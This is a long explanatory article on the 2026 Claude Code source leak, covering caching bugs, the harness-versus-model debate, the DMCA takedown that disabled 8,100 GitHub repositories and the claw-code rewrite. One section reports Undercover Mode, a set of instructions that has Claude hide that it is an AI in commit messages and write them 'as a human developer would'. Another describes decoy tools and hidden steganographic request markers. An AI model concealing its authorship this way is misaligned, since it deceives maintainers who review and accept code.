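Anthropic fixed the resume fault in version 2.1.91, according to *Claude Code Cache Bug Analysis* (2026), a 3 April blog post that listed other problems as still open. Later in April, Anthropic attributed the fast-draining limits mainly to a different bug. A change it released on 26 March was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it deleted the reasoning at every exchange, which kept breaking the cache and made Claude forgetful. Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

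This explanation fits the complaints of late March, but some users said the problem had lasted for months, which a change made on 26 March can't explain. Several faults probably contributed. The Reddit patch fixed a real fault but did not solve the whole problem, which many of the post's readers had hoped it would.

### Does the harness or the model matter more?

Many developers concluded from the leak that Claude Code's advantage lay in its harness. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* describes the contest between coding tools as now "about who has the best harness". Mint Security used the heading "The Harness Is the Product". VentureBeat expected competitors to build similar agents with a fraction of the research budget.

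People who argue this often cite the figure that only 1.6% of Claude Code's source is "AI decision logic" and the other 98.4% is harness. Liu and colleagues took the number from a community analysis, which belongs to their weakest grade of evidence, and called it an estimate. It was stated with more certainty as it was repeated. The project page for *Dive into Claude Code* drops the qualification and opens with "Only 1.6%". *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a later paper on the design of AI systems, reports it as something an independent study "found".

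The estimate amounts to about 8,200 of the 512,000 lines, and it depends on what counts as decision logic. The coordinator's written instructions, for example, could be counted or left out. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't support the conclusion, because the source code doesn't include the model. A low share of decision logic in the harness means that the engineers left most decisions to the model, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret it.

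Course notes from the University of Virginia advise agent developers that "the model provides the intelligence" and that they should not second-guess it with elaborate decision trees. The best evidence for this view is still the SWE-bench Verified score of the 100-line Mini-SWE-Agent.

The harness can still make a measurable difference. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which an automated system kept revising a harness that began with only a command line. The revised harness reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified and also helped models from other families. The gains came from improvements to the tools, memory and the code between the model and its tools, while changes to the standing instructions alone did not help. Instructions can also lower performance. In April Anthropic told Claude to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers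 to 100. One set of tests later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days.

Competitors have copied parts of Claude Code. Barbaste and colleagues found that by July, Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, the points where users can insert their own commands, and could import its saved sessions. OpenHands, an open-source agent, could read Claude Code plugins. But users and outside developers work with these parts directly, so rivals could have learned them without the leak. Copying them makes it easier for customers to switch, which is a good reason to do it whether or not Anthropic's design is the best.

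The two lessons apply to different kinds of work. On a self-contained programming problem, the model seems to matter most, and a small harness is enough. In daily use, the harness largely determines what a session costs, what the agent remembers and which actions it may take without asking. The caching faults, for example, raised subscribers' costs. Anthropic saw both effects when it tested its automatic code reviewer on the changes that had caused the bug of 26 March. When given all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then began changing the reviewer so that it could give the model those extra repositories.

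## The arguments over Undercover Mode and decoy tools

Most of the harness helps Claude do its work, but some of the sharpest arguments were about the parts that protect Anthropic. Kilo writes that Undercover Mode got more attention than any other finding. The mode kept Anthropic's internal names and any sign of Claude's help out of public code contributions. Other protective features targeted competitors who copied Claude and programs that used it without permission.

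### What the mode does, and for whom

Undercover Mode controls what Claude writes in commit messages, the short descriptions saved with each change to a repository, and in the titles and descriptions of pull requests. A project's maintainers read these when they decide whether to accept a change. The mode takes up about 90 lines in a file named undercover.ts. It adds a passage to the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model.

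WaveSpeed's *Claude Code Undercover Mode*, an article on a software vendor's blog, quotes the start of the passage. The passage tells Claude that it is "operating UNDERCOVER in a PUBLIC/OPEN-SOURCE repository" and that its messages must contain nothing internal to Anthropic, and adds, "Do not blow your cover." The forbidden items include model codenames, unreleased version numbers and the names of staff chat channels. Hacker News user mzajc copied out further lines, which ban the phrase "Claude Code", "any mention that you are an AI" and "Co-Authored-By lines or any other attribution". (Programmers add a Co-Authored-By line to a commit message to credit a second author.) According to Kilo, the instructions also tell Claude to write commit messages "as a human developer would".

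The mode applied only to Anthropic's own staff. WaveSpeed reports that it switches on automatically when the user type is "ant", meaning an Anthropic employee, and the repository is public. Anthropic sets the user type when it builds the program, so a customer's copy could not enter the mode. Some coverage left out this restriction. Scientific American said the code removed such references whenever the tool worked on public repositories, which could easily lead readers to think the mode applied to every customer.

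By default, Claude Code adds a Co-Authored-By line to customers' commits, and a documented setting lets them change or remove it. Anthropic's employees had less choice over Undercover Mode, which Alex Kim called "a one-way door" because they could force it on but not off.

Models don't always follow instructions. tacone, another Hacker News user, told a model never to credit itself, found this unreliable, and added a script that deletes any credit that still appears. Some contributions that Anthropic's staff made in Undercover Mode may therefore carry a credit despite the ban.

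### Why maintainers might want to know

"Hiding internal codenames is reasonable," Kim wrote, but having the AI "actively pretend to be human is a different thing."

On Hacker News, mikkupikku made the fullest moral case, arguing that many people object to AI-written code and that leaving out the label is "a deliberate lie of omission" even if all their reasons are bad. mikkupikku compared it to frying a veggie burger in bacon grease for someone who doesn't eat meat. The cook may think the guest's beliefs are silly, but the guest should still get to decide.

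Reviewers also had practical reasons for wanting AI-written code to be labelled. One said that AI code needs a different kind of review because it "makes different kinds of mistakes". Another had found that AI-written changes from less skilled colleagues looked competent, and now downloaded all of their code and inspected every line. A project may also have a legal interest in the label, since it is unsettled how far copyright covers AI-written code.

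Many users disliked the label itself. The user manbitesdog argued that a project's history should record who is accountable for a change, "not your Bill of Tools". Others compared the label to "Sent from my iPhone", the advertisement iPhones add to emails. This is a fair complaint about a credit that names a product, but it doesn't justify hiding the AI altogether. One of the people who made it wanted to replace the label with a plain warning that the code was AI-generated.

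One person defended leaving out the label more bluntly, saying that some maintainers are "hysterical" about AI. That argument supports the critics, because if maintainers would treat a contribution differently knowing an AI wrote it, the information matters to their decision, and hiding it takes part of that decision away from them.

Kilo summarizes a broader worry from the engineering blog of Layer5, a software company. If a tool will hide its identity in commits, users may wonder what else it hides. In March this was only a suspicion, because Undercover Mode hid Claude's work from outside maintainers but nothing from the user.

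### The codename explanation

Other readers thought the critics had misunderstood the file. One of them, hombre_fatal, called the matter "a nothingburger" and argued that the instructions were clearly for use inside Anthropic, because ordinary customers have no internal codenames or staff channels to protect. Trend Micro, a security company, and AkitaOnRails both describe the mode as a way to stop the AI from accidentally revealing internal information.

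The need to keep unreleased models secret explains most of the Undercover Mode file. Anthropic's staff use these models, and a careless commit message could reveal one. Secrecy is also a reason to ban the usual Co-Authored-By line, which contains the model's name and version.

Protecting codenames does not explain the ban on "any mention that you are an AI". The instructions also forbid "Generated with Claude Code", which reveals no secret because Claude Code is a public product. Anthropic could have protected every codename and still let Claude add "written with AI assistance". The critics are therefore right that the instructions hide AI authorship as well as internal names, though this applied only to staff, as their opponents say.

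Kim's phrase "pretend to be human" slightly overstates the text. The quoted lines cover commit messages and pull requests, and they include no instruction for Claude to deny being an AI if a maintainer asks. The phrase "as a human developer would" could also be partly advice about style, since AI models tend to write long, showy commit messages. A named employee still submitted the work and was responsible for it. But a maintainer reading the message would have assumed that a person wrote the code, and Anthropic designed the instructions to leave that impression.

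Commenters offered other motives. petcat thought Anthropic wanted to spare Claude ridicule if its code was bad, and another user suspected that the company was using unpaid maintainers to test its models. The published lines support neither theory, and they can't show how many contributions Anthropic's staff made this way.

Anthropic did not respond when Scientific American asked for comment. It has since announced a different policy on marking AI output, to comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to the United Nations University article *Provenance, Not Proof*, Anthropic will embed an imperceptible watermark in Claude's text and attach signed records of origin to some types of file. This would do little to help a maintainer reading a commit message, because a person can't see the watermark.

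### Decoy tools and the client check

Anthropic had also built defences against distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. A competitor can send Claude many tasks, record the responses and use them as training examples. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale.

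ModemGuides' *Claude Code Leak* describes one of the defences. When a certain flag is on, Claude Code requests that Anthropic's servers add definitions of fake tools to the list the model receives. Someone who records the traffic can't easily tell the fake tools from the real ones, and a model trained on the recordings could learn to call tools that do nothing.

The leaked program also had a check that lets Anthropic's servers tell whether a request comes from a genuine copy of Claude Code or from other software posing as it. The background was the quarrel with OpenCode that Kim mentioned. Anthropic offered subscription prices only for use in its own program, and it couldn't enforce that condition without a check.

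Both defences have a reasonable purpose. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and the company has a right to set the terms on which it sells access. A decoy needs some secrecy because it stops working once the copier can identify it, and the leak probably made this one less useful.

The objection to the decoy tools is that customers did not know about them. According to ModemGuides, the servers add the fake tool definitions silently, so Claude would read them even while working for a paying customer who had copied nothing. Anthropic could have disclosed that it sometimes alters requests to deter copying, without revealing how. The source code doesn't show whether Anthropic had turned the flag on, so it is unclear whether the decoys affected any customer's work.

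### The hidden markers

The dispute revived on 30 June 2026, when two people published similar findings about version 2.1.196 of Claude Code. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777. Thereallo (2026) inspected the program for privacy reasons and gave a detailed account in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. Both worked from the compressed program that every user has, so neither needed the leaked source.

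The marks were in the sentence that gives the model the date, "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Claude Code could change the apostrophe to one of three others that look almost identical and replace the hyphens with slashes. With four possible apostrophes and two date formats, the sentence could carry eight different signals. Hiding a message inside something ordinary is called steganography.

The program did this only if the user had set it to send requests somewhere other than directly to Anthropic, such as through a proxy, a server that passes requests on. The slashes meant the computer's clock was set to a Chinese time zone. The apostrophe showed whether the proxy's address was on a built-in list, contained the name of a Chinese AI laboratory, or both. ifeng's *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says the list had 147 entries, including addresses of Baidu,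 Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, and of many services that resell access to Claude.

A GitHub report also confirmed the mechanism in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196, according to ifeng's *实锤了* (2026). Anthropic admitted the feature existed. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, described it on X as "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation. Shihipar said the team had since built stronger protections, had been "meaning to take this down for a while", and would remove the feature in the next day's release.

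LegitMichel777 traced the markers back to version 2.1.91, which came out on 2 April. The March date Shihipar gave may refer to the start of the project or to internal tests. The feature did not appear in the release notes for 2.1.91, and Anthropic had disguised the list of addresses so that a simple text search of the program would not find it.

Thereallo accepted that Anthropic could reasonably look for resellers and copiers, and called the code "not a malicious feature". But Thereallo thought Anthropic should have used a documented signal and mentioned it in the release notes, and said that hiding it "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Thereallo also expected the code to mark mostly developers with unusual but legitimate setups, such as a company that sends all its AI traffic through an internal gateway.

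A technical argument supports hiding the signal in the prompt. A reseller's proxy could discard a separate report to Anthropic, but it has to pass on the prompt or Claude can't answer. An open signal might therefore have caught fewer resellers. This justifies keeping the method secret, but Anthropic could still have told customers that it checked for resellers. It discloses its watermark, which is also imperceptible, in a public help article. 屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码，官方回应*, noted that Anthropic neither disputed the technical details nor explained why it had said nothing.

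The affair settled Layer5's question from March. Anthropic had put a concealed feature in the copies of Claude Code that it gave to customers, two days after the leak, while developers were arguing about Undercover Mode. Reading the leaked code could not have revealed the feature, because the leaked version was 2.1.88 and the feature first appeared in 2.1.91.

Otherwise, the finding adds less than the angrier reactions suggested. LegitMichel777 called the markers "a fundamental violation of user trust" and warned that a program with such wide access to a computer could be used to take files or even control the machine. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) argued more mildly that developers who grant this access expect bugs and some usage reports but not a hidden channel. Such access is a good reason to demand openness, but the markers carried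 only a rough classification of the user's connection, and nothing in the published code copied anyone's files. People who connected directly to Anthropic got the normal sentence. The markers were ordinary code written by engineers, so they are not evidence that Claude itself concealed anything, and they have no direct connection with Undercover Mode.

### The warning from Beijing

Chinese developers were already angry. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but many people there use it through proxies or with foreign phone numbers and payment cards. An article on Huxiu, a Chinese business and technology site, reported on 1 July that Anthropic had just closed nearly all the accounts of users in China. The author, who had lost one of two paid subscriptions, called the markers a far sneakier trick than the tracker users had found in Anthropic's emails about the closures.

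Alibaba, one of the companies on the list, told employees they could not use Claude Code from 10 July, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database, a security platform run by China's industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" that posed "a severe threat". The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), a Reuters report, says the warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. The platform said Claude Code could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without their consent.

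The facts behind the warning are mostly right, but "backdoor" is a poor name for the markers. The word usually means a hidden way into a system, and the markers only sent out a small amount of information. A time zone is only a rough guide to location. The platform's phrase about identity may have come from another part of the request, which, in the code that Thereallo published, can include the user's email address in plain text. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* points out that Anthropic has not published a technical report on the feature, which would have helped to settle such questions.

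Anthropic at first gave no comment to Reuters or AFP. On 9 July, Chow (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* that the company had since replied that users in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code at all. This was true, but it didn't address the complaint about consent, which applied equally to developers elsewhere whose requests went through a proxy. The Chinese platform advised people to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a newer one, from which Anthropic had removed the code.

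## The takedown that disabled 8,100 GitHub repositories

Anthropic's response to the leak angered developers three months before anyone found the hidden markers. Late on 31 March, less than a day after Chaofan Shou's post, the company sent GitHub a copyright notice about the leaked code. GitHub responded by disabling about 8,100 repositories, many of which had never contained any of that code.

### The copies on GitHub

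Anthropic aimed the notice at nirholas/claude-code, a repository where the user nirholas had posted the readable source. PiunikaWeb describes it as the original leaked repository. Other users had also uploaded the files, and reporters rarely said which copy's stars they were counting. Axios wrote that the code gathered thousands of stars within hours. The website AI Directory reported more than 5,000 stars on one copy during the first day, well above Sharma's early count.

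| Stars | Forks | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,100 | 1,900 | 31 March | Sharma |
| More than 5,000 | Not given | 31 March | AI Directory |
| More than 84,000 | 82,000 | About 1 April | The Hacker News |
| Not given | More than 40,000 | Undated | *Inside Claude Code* |

The two largest fork counts can't be for nirholas/claude-code. GitHub counted only about 8,100 repositories in the fork network it disabled, and a fork network includes a repository and all the forks that descend from it. Other accounts give the figures of 84,000 and 82,000 for the repository that became claw-code, a rewrite of the program, so The Hacker News was probably counting that one. The 40,000 figure may be an earlier count of the same repository.

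A fork network includes only copies that users made with GitHub's fork function. Someone who downloads the files and uploads them as a new project starts a separate network, and a takedown notice against the original network doesn't affect it.

### How a copyright notice works

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, protects websites from liability for what their users post if the sites follow a set procedure for removing it. Without this protection, known as a safe harbour, a host could owe up to $150,000 in damages for a single infringement, according to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*.

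A copyright owner starts the procedure by sending a notice that identifies the original work and the copies. The owner swears under penalty of perjury that the information is accurate. GitHub checks that the notice is complete but does not judge whether the claim is right. If the owner objects to only part of a repository, GitHub gives the user about one business day to remove that part. If the owner claims that the entire repository infringes, GitHub disables it without first giving the user that time.

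A user who thinks the copyright owner has made a mistake can send a counter notice. The owner then has 10 to 14 days to file a lawsuit, and if they don't, GitHub restores the repository. Someone with a good defence can therefore lose access to a project for two weeks. In *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, a post on the intellectual-property blog IPKat, Jenkins (2026) objects that the procedure presumes infringement without court oversight. Jenkins mentions that some developers have suggested requiring a refundable deposit from anyone who files a notice.

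Six days before the leak, the US Supreme Court had slightly eased the pressure on platforms by ruling that Cox, an internet provider, was not liable merely for serving customers who might infringe copyright. GitHub, which had argued for this outcome, called it "a landmark victory for the open internet". But unlike Cox, GitHub stores the disputed files, so it still had good reason to stay within the safe harbour.

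### The rule for forks

Forks make the procedure harder to apply. GitHub's system links them to the parent repository, so disabling the parent used to disable every fork automatically. In October 2014 GitHub promised to stop doing this because, as its *A Better DMCA Process* explained, a fork may differ significantly from its parent. Copyright owners would have to investigate each fork and name it in the notice, and GitHub would split the network to keep the other forks online.

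GitHub has since added two exceptions. If people are still forking a repository and the copyright owner has named every existing fork, GitHub also disables any new forks that appear before it processes the notice. If a network has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of it after the copyright owner reviews a representative number of forks and swears that "all or most" of them infringe as much as the parent does.

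The exception has a practical justification, because nobody can inspect thousands of forks by hand while new ones keep appearing. But the words "or most" allow a copyright owner to swear to that sentence truthfully while knowing that a large minority of the forks don't infringe. The 2014 promise was meant to protect the users who have those forks.

### From one repository to 8,100

Anthropic's public Claude Code repository contains documentation, examples and skills (written instructions that Claude can load for a particular task), but not the program's readable source. Developers fork the repository for ordinary reasons, such as proposing a correction.

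In *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain*, galratner writes that the repository named in Anthropic's notice was connected to Anthropic's own public repository. Since repositories join a network only through forking, nirholas had most likely forked Anthropic's project and then added the leaked files to the fork. The later complaints support this explanation, because developers who had forked only Anthropic's public repository lost their forks in the same takedown.

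Anthropic's takedown notice named nirholas/claude-code and 96 of its forks. The company's lawyer stated that the entire repository infringed, which removed the warning period, and used GitHub's wording to say that "all or most" of the forks infringed too. The network had far more than 100 repositories, so GitHub applied its exception for large networks. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which reproduces a PCMag report, quotes GitHub as saying it processed the notice against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories".

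The 96 forks were just over 1% of that network. Whoever prepared the notice had probably looked at known copies of the leak rather than a random sample of the network. Even if only one repository in twenty had been an innocent fork, a random sample of 96 would have included at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

GitHub also bears some responsibility. Under its policy, it only "may consider" disabling a large network, so it had a choice. It could have noticed that the network was connected to the complaining company's own repository. It could also have treated the named forks separately, as it did soon afterwards. In its defence, GitHub tells copyright owners plainly that it does not investigate forks and relies on them to do so.

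Anthropic had used the same sentence a year earlier, after the leak of February 2025, in a notice dated 10 March 2025 against the repository dnakov/claude-code (GitHub, 2025). Anthropic listed about 190 forks, and GitHub disabled a network of 438 repositories, including the parent. A second Anthropic notice from the same day was against a coding assistant that another user had built from extracted Claude Code source (GitHub, 2025). Anthropic named 11 forks in that notice, and GitHub disabled 15 repositories under the exception for projects that people are still forking.

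Anthropic therefore knew from experience that GitHub might disable forks the company had not named. But it had listed more than two in five of the forks in the larger 2025 case, compared with about one in 85 in 2026. Because the sentence covered a much larger share of the forks in 2026, Anthropic needed to check it more carefully.

### One notice, not thousands

Anthropic filed a single takedown request that disabled 8,100 repositories, but many accounts say it filed 8,100 notices. Jenkins makes this error in the headline and again near the beginning, then correctly writes further down that the takedown disabled 8,100 repositories. GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code* makes the same error in its headline, though the text below refers to a single request. The Wall Street Journal correctly described "a copyright takedown request" in a passage quoted in Slashdot's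 *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026).

GitHub's annual totals make it implausible that one company sent 8,100 notices in a day. Jenkins reports that GitHub handled 2,661 DMCA notices in all of 2025, so 8,100 would be three years' worth. Those notices affected 47,228 repositories, or about 18 per notice, according to Van der Sar's figure in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* (Jenkins gives 47,288).

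The Journal was less accurate about what GitHub had removed, which it described as "more than 8,000 copies and adaptations" of the source. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeated the figure as a count of clones. But the total included forks of Anthropic's public repository that contained no leaked code, so the number of real copies in the network was lower. Nobody has published a count of those.

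GitHub has processed larger takedowns. Van der Sar found one from August 2025 that covered 9,225 repositories, and a much larger one followed in November 2026. A company complained about four files in Wand-Enhancer, a program that unlocks paid features of a gaming app, and included the sentence about "all or most" of the forks. GitHub processed the notice against a network of 102,000 repositories.

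The same month, the games publisher Take-Two complained about an unofficial attempt to run *Grand Theft Auto VI* on PCs. GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026) reports that the complaint mentioned more than 2,900 forks, while GitHub counted 3,007 repositories in the network. After a further Take-Two notice, GitHub disabled two more repositories and about 6,100 forks, 松本 reported on 2 December in *『GTA6』無断でのPC移植を巡りテイクツーが新たなDMCA削除要請* (2026). GitHub evidently kept the exception after the Claude Code mistake.

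### The developers caught in the sweep

People who had posted the leaked code were not very surprised when it was taken down. One wrote on X, "anthropic lawyers just woke up and taking down my repository." Most of the anger came from people who had not posted the code.

Theo Browne, a developer with a large online following, had a fork of the public repository in which he had only edited a skill for a pull request. Danila Poyarkov received a takedown just for forking the public repository. Daniel San got a similar email about a fork that contained only skills, examples and documentation. Somebody replied that this was "like getting a parking ticket for using a public sidewalk". A Slashdot reader pointed out that people fork public projects to show support and to help find and report bugs, so Anthropic's takedown had affected some of the people helping it.

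Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the incident DMCA abuse and said it was "neither OK, nor legal" to file a takedown against something that breaks no copyright. The takedown is hard to defend, but the known facts don't show that it was illegal. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* explains that perjury requires an intentional lie, and that the DMCA provides for damages against someone who "knowingly" makes a serious misrepresentation. A careless sworn statement is therefore not necessarily unlawful, even if it does a lot of harm. Anthropic had not named Browne's fork, and there is no evidence that its lawyer knew the network included forks of the public repository.

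Anthropic soon asked GitHub to limit the takedown to nirholas's repository and the 96 forks Anthropic had listed, and to reinstate the rest, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, a summary of an Ars Technica report. That left 97 repositories disabled and about 8,000 to restore. Jenkins puts the change within hours of the original takedown. Without this change, each owner would have had to send a counter notice and wait.

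Boris Cherny wrote, "This was not intentional, we've been working with GitHub to fix it." Thariq Shihipar, an engineer, called it "a communication mistake".

Anthropic probably did not intend the result, since it gained nothing from disabling forks of its own public project. Anthropic and GitHub may well have misunderstood each other, as Shihipar said, but that does not fully explain the takedown, since GitHub could disable the whole network only because Anthropic's lawyer had sworn to a statement about it. If communication failed, it probably also failed inside Anthropic, between the lawyers who wrote the notice and the engineers who could have told them what was in the network.

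### The charge of hypocrisy

Other critics objected to Anthropic using copyright law at all. In 2025 the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books it had gathered to train Claude. TechRadar's *'The irony is rich'* contrasted this settlement with the takedown and collected reactions from Reddit, where users called AI chatbots "plagiarism machines". On Slashdot, a highly rated comment mocked a company "built on other peoples works" for suing over copyright, though Anthropic had not sued anyone. galratner titled one section of the post "When Your Legal Strategy Is Worse Than Your DevOps" (DevOps is the work of building and releasing software).

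A company doesn't lose its own copyright by infringing someone else's. Anthropic has the same right to object to copies of its program as the authors had to object to copies of their books. The claw-code rewrite soon raised the separate question of whether that right covers code that Claude wrote.

Some Slashdot readers thought that Anthropic had given up its claim to the code by publishing it, even accidentally. This argument would not help the critics, because the authors had also published their books, deliberately, and few people think that this entitled Anthropic to take pirated copies.

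A better defence is that training a model differs from republishing a work. AI companies argue that training on copyrighted text is lawful, but they don't argue that anyone may post the full text online, which is what people had done with Claude Code's source. So the takedown was consistent with Anthropic's legal position on training. It is much harder to reconcile with the pirated books, because the company had acquired complete copies from people who had no right to share them, much as developers did when they downloaded the leaked source.

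Anthropic also had a sound legal reason to send the notice. A Slashdot reader called nomadic thought it was "a smart move" if Anthropic ever wanted to pursue a company for using its code, because that company could otherwise ask why Anthropic had never tried to have the copies removed. Another reader added that a defendant might claim to have copied from an unmarked repository without knowing whose code it was. *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026), advice from the law firm Venable, treats an accidental release of source code as a serious failure to protect intellectual property, even if the software works as designed.

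The critics' argument is stronger when they compare the remedies. Anthropic used one form to get thousands of repositories disabled in a few hours, without a judge's review, while the authors had to bring a lawsuit. Other copyright owners are still in court with the company. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) describes a September filing in a suit by music publishers, who had brought a claim under a different part of the DMCA from the takedown procedure. Anthropic was already trying to have that claim dismissed, and told the judge that a new ruling supported its position. An appeals court had rejected claims about an AI coding model in a case against GitHub.

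Anthropic was entitled to send the notice and would have been unwise not to. But its history gave it less claim to sympathy than most victims of a leak have, and it greatly weakened that claim by disabling the repositories of people who had done nothing wrong.

### How much of the code stayed available

The takedown made the leaked files harder to find. PiunikaWeb wrote on 1 April that direct copies were vanishing while rewritten versions stayed online and gained users. Casual readers who followed a link to a disabled repository may have stopped looking.

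The code stayed online after the takedown, even on GitHub. The Hacker News reported that the source was still available in a public repository there, and by then copies had spread well beyond the network that Anthropic had named. The retraction probably also helped keep the code available. Anthropic narrowed its request to a list of addresses, so GitHub had no reason to keep any other fork disabled, even one containing the leaked files, unless Anthropic named it in a new notice.

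Slashdot readers had expected this. One recalled DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs that the film industry had tried and failed to suppress. Another, HiThere, assumed that all of Anthropic's real competitors had copies before the takedown and thought the notice might worsen the damage.

GitHub also could not remove the copies that people had downloaded. Liu and colleagues had nearly all of the files for the study they published in mid-April, and Barbaste and colleagues still had a copy to work from in July.

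## The claw-code rewrite and the copyright questions it raised

Anthropic's notice covered copies of its files but not claw-code, a rewrite of Claude Code in other programming languages that became far more popular than any known copy. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, published the first version on the day of the leak. Admirers said Anthropic could not use copyright law against it. The dispute also drew attention to the fact, awkward for Anthropic, that Claude had written much of the original.

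### Jin's overnight port

Jin was already known as one of Claude Code's heaviest users. The Wall Street Journal reported on 21 March that he had used 25 billion tokens in the previous year and had flown to San Francisco for the program's first birthday party. He also used OpenAI's Codex, which he thought was better at reasoning, though he found Claude Code's output cleaner.

The project's introductory page, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (2026), quotes that article and gives Jin's account of the night. His phone woke him at 4 am on 31 March with news of the leak. His girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action against him just for having the code on his machine, so he "ported the core features to Python from scratch" and published the result before sunrise. He used Codex through oh-my-codex, a program by Yeachan Heo that can have several agents review work in parallel and keep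 an agent working until its output passes a check.

The timing in this account is roughly right. The repository dates the Python code to 8:16 am Pacific time, more than an hour after sunrise on the West Coast, but Jin may have posted an earlier version. Either way, he had finished before Anthropic sent its takedown notice late that day. Natural20's newsletter *Claude Code Got Cloned in 2 Hours* wrongly says that Jin acted because takedown notices had begun to arrive.

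The Python version was far from a working copy of Claude Code. According to Jin's page, two of its files held lists describing the original's commands and tools, and another produced a summary of the porting work. The commands documented on the page print or check these lists, and none sends a request to a model or edits a user's files. The page says the port was "not yet a complete one-to-one replacement", so O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* is wrong to say that a developer had rewritten "the entire thing in Python".

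A second version, in the faster language Rust, was under way the same day. By that evening it had a command line and passed its automated tests, but according to a note in the repository, nobody had yet tried its typed commands in a live conversation with a model. AnCodepawl later described the Rust version as a working tool of about 20,000 lines that could write code with Claude. According to Jenkins, Jin said free credit for Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, had "greatly helped with the rewrite".

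### What became of the project

The repository later moved from Jin's account to a group called UltraWorkers. *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, an entry in the software directory There's An AI For That, preserves a notice that the repository was locked during the transfer and work was continuing in another one. Interest then faded quickly. Star History's *ultraworkers/claw-code* (2026) recorded 191,900 stars on 19 May, but only 89 new ones that week.

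By June the project no longer presented itself as a rival to Claude Code. UltraWorkers' *Claw Code* calls the repository "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch" and says AI agents maintain it. It recommends two other harnesses for real work.

Any rewrite of a fast-changing program has trouble keeping up. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, described the problem in November (quoted in Willison, 2026). While AI agents spent just over three weeks converting curl's 185,000 lines of C into Rust, curl's developers fixed about 200 bugs, and none of the rewrites had those fixes. Claude Code also changes quickly. Anthropic went through more than a hundred version numbers between the leak and the end of June.

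### The star records

Jin's page calls claw-code the fastest repository in history to pass 50,000 stars, "in just 2 hours after publication". Other accounts say it passed 100,000 within a day. Claw Times complained that the project's own materials gave three different totals in one week, but the count was rising so fast that the totals may have been recorded at different times.

| Stars | Forks | Date | Source |
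|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Not given | 31 March | *Rewriting Project Claw Code* |
| 72,000 | 72,600 | Undated, within the first week | Claw Times |
| More than 84,000 | 82,000 | About 1 April | The Hacker News |
| 105,000 | Not given | 24 hours after publication | AnCodepawl |
| More than 136,000 | 102,000 | Within 48 hours | Natural20 |
| 161,396 | 101,024 | Undated, during the transfer | There's An AI For That |
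| 191,900 | 109,900 | 19 May | Star History |

Some of those stars were for Anthropic's code, because the repository originally held the leaked files. Jin writes on his page that the leaked snapshot is "no longer part of the tracked repository state" and that he did not want it to "remain the main tracked source tree". An earlier version of the page, *Claude Code Python Porting Workspace*, survives in another user's fork and uses the name claude-code rather than claw-code.

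The newsletter Latent Space, in an issue also titled *The Claude Code Source Leak*, relays a post on X that the repository had 32,600 stars and 44,300 forks before fear of legal action led to the Python conversion. The newsletter warns that such counts may apply to a particular copy at a particular time. The repository is almost certainly Jin's, though, because someone used Codex to convert its leaked files to Python out of legal worry.

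If the count is right, nearly two-thirds of the first 50,000 stars came before there was any Python code. This could also explain the two-hour figure, since a repository that already had 32,600 stars needed only 17,400 more to reach 50,000. It would also be consistent with the unusually large number of forks.

Whether claw-code was the "fastest-growing" repository depends on the measure. In September Star History (2026) reported that DeepSeek Harness, a project from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had gained 74,578 stars on the day it was created, the largest one-day gain of any repository. Claw-code therefore can't have gained 100,000 in one calendar day. It could have done so in 24 hours spanning 31 March and 1 April, which would be consistent with the other counts.

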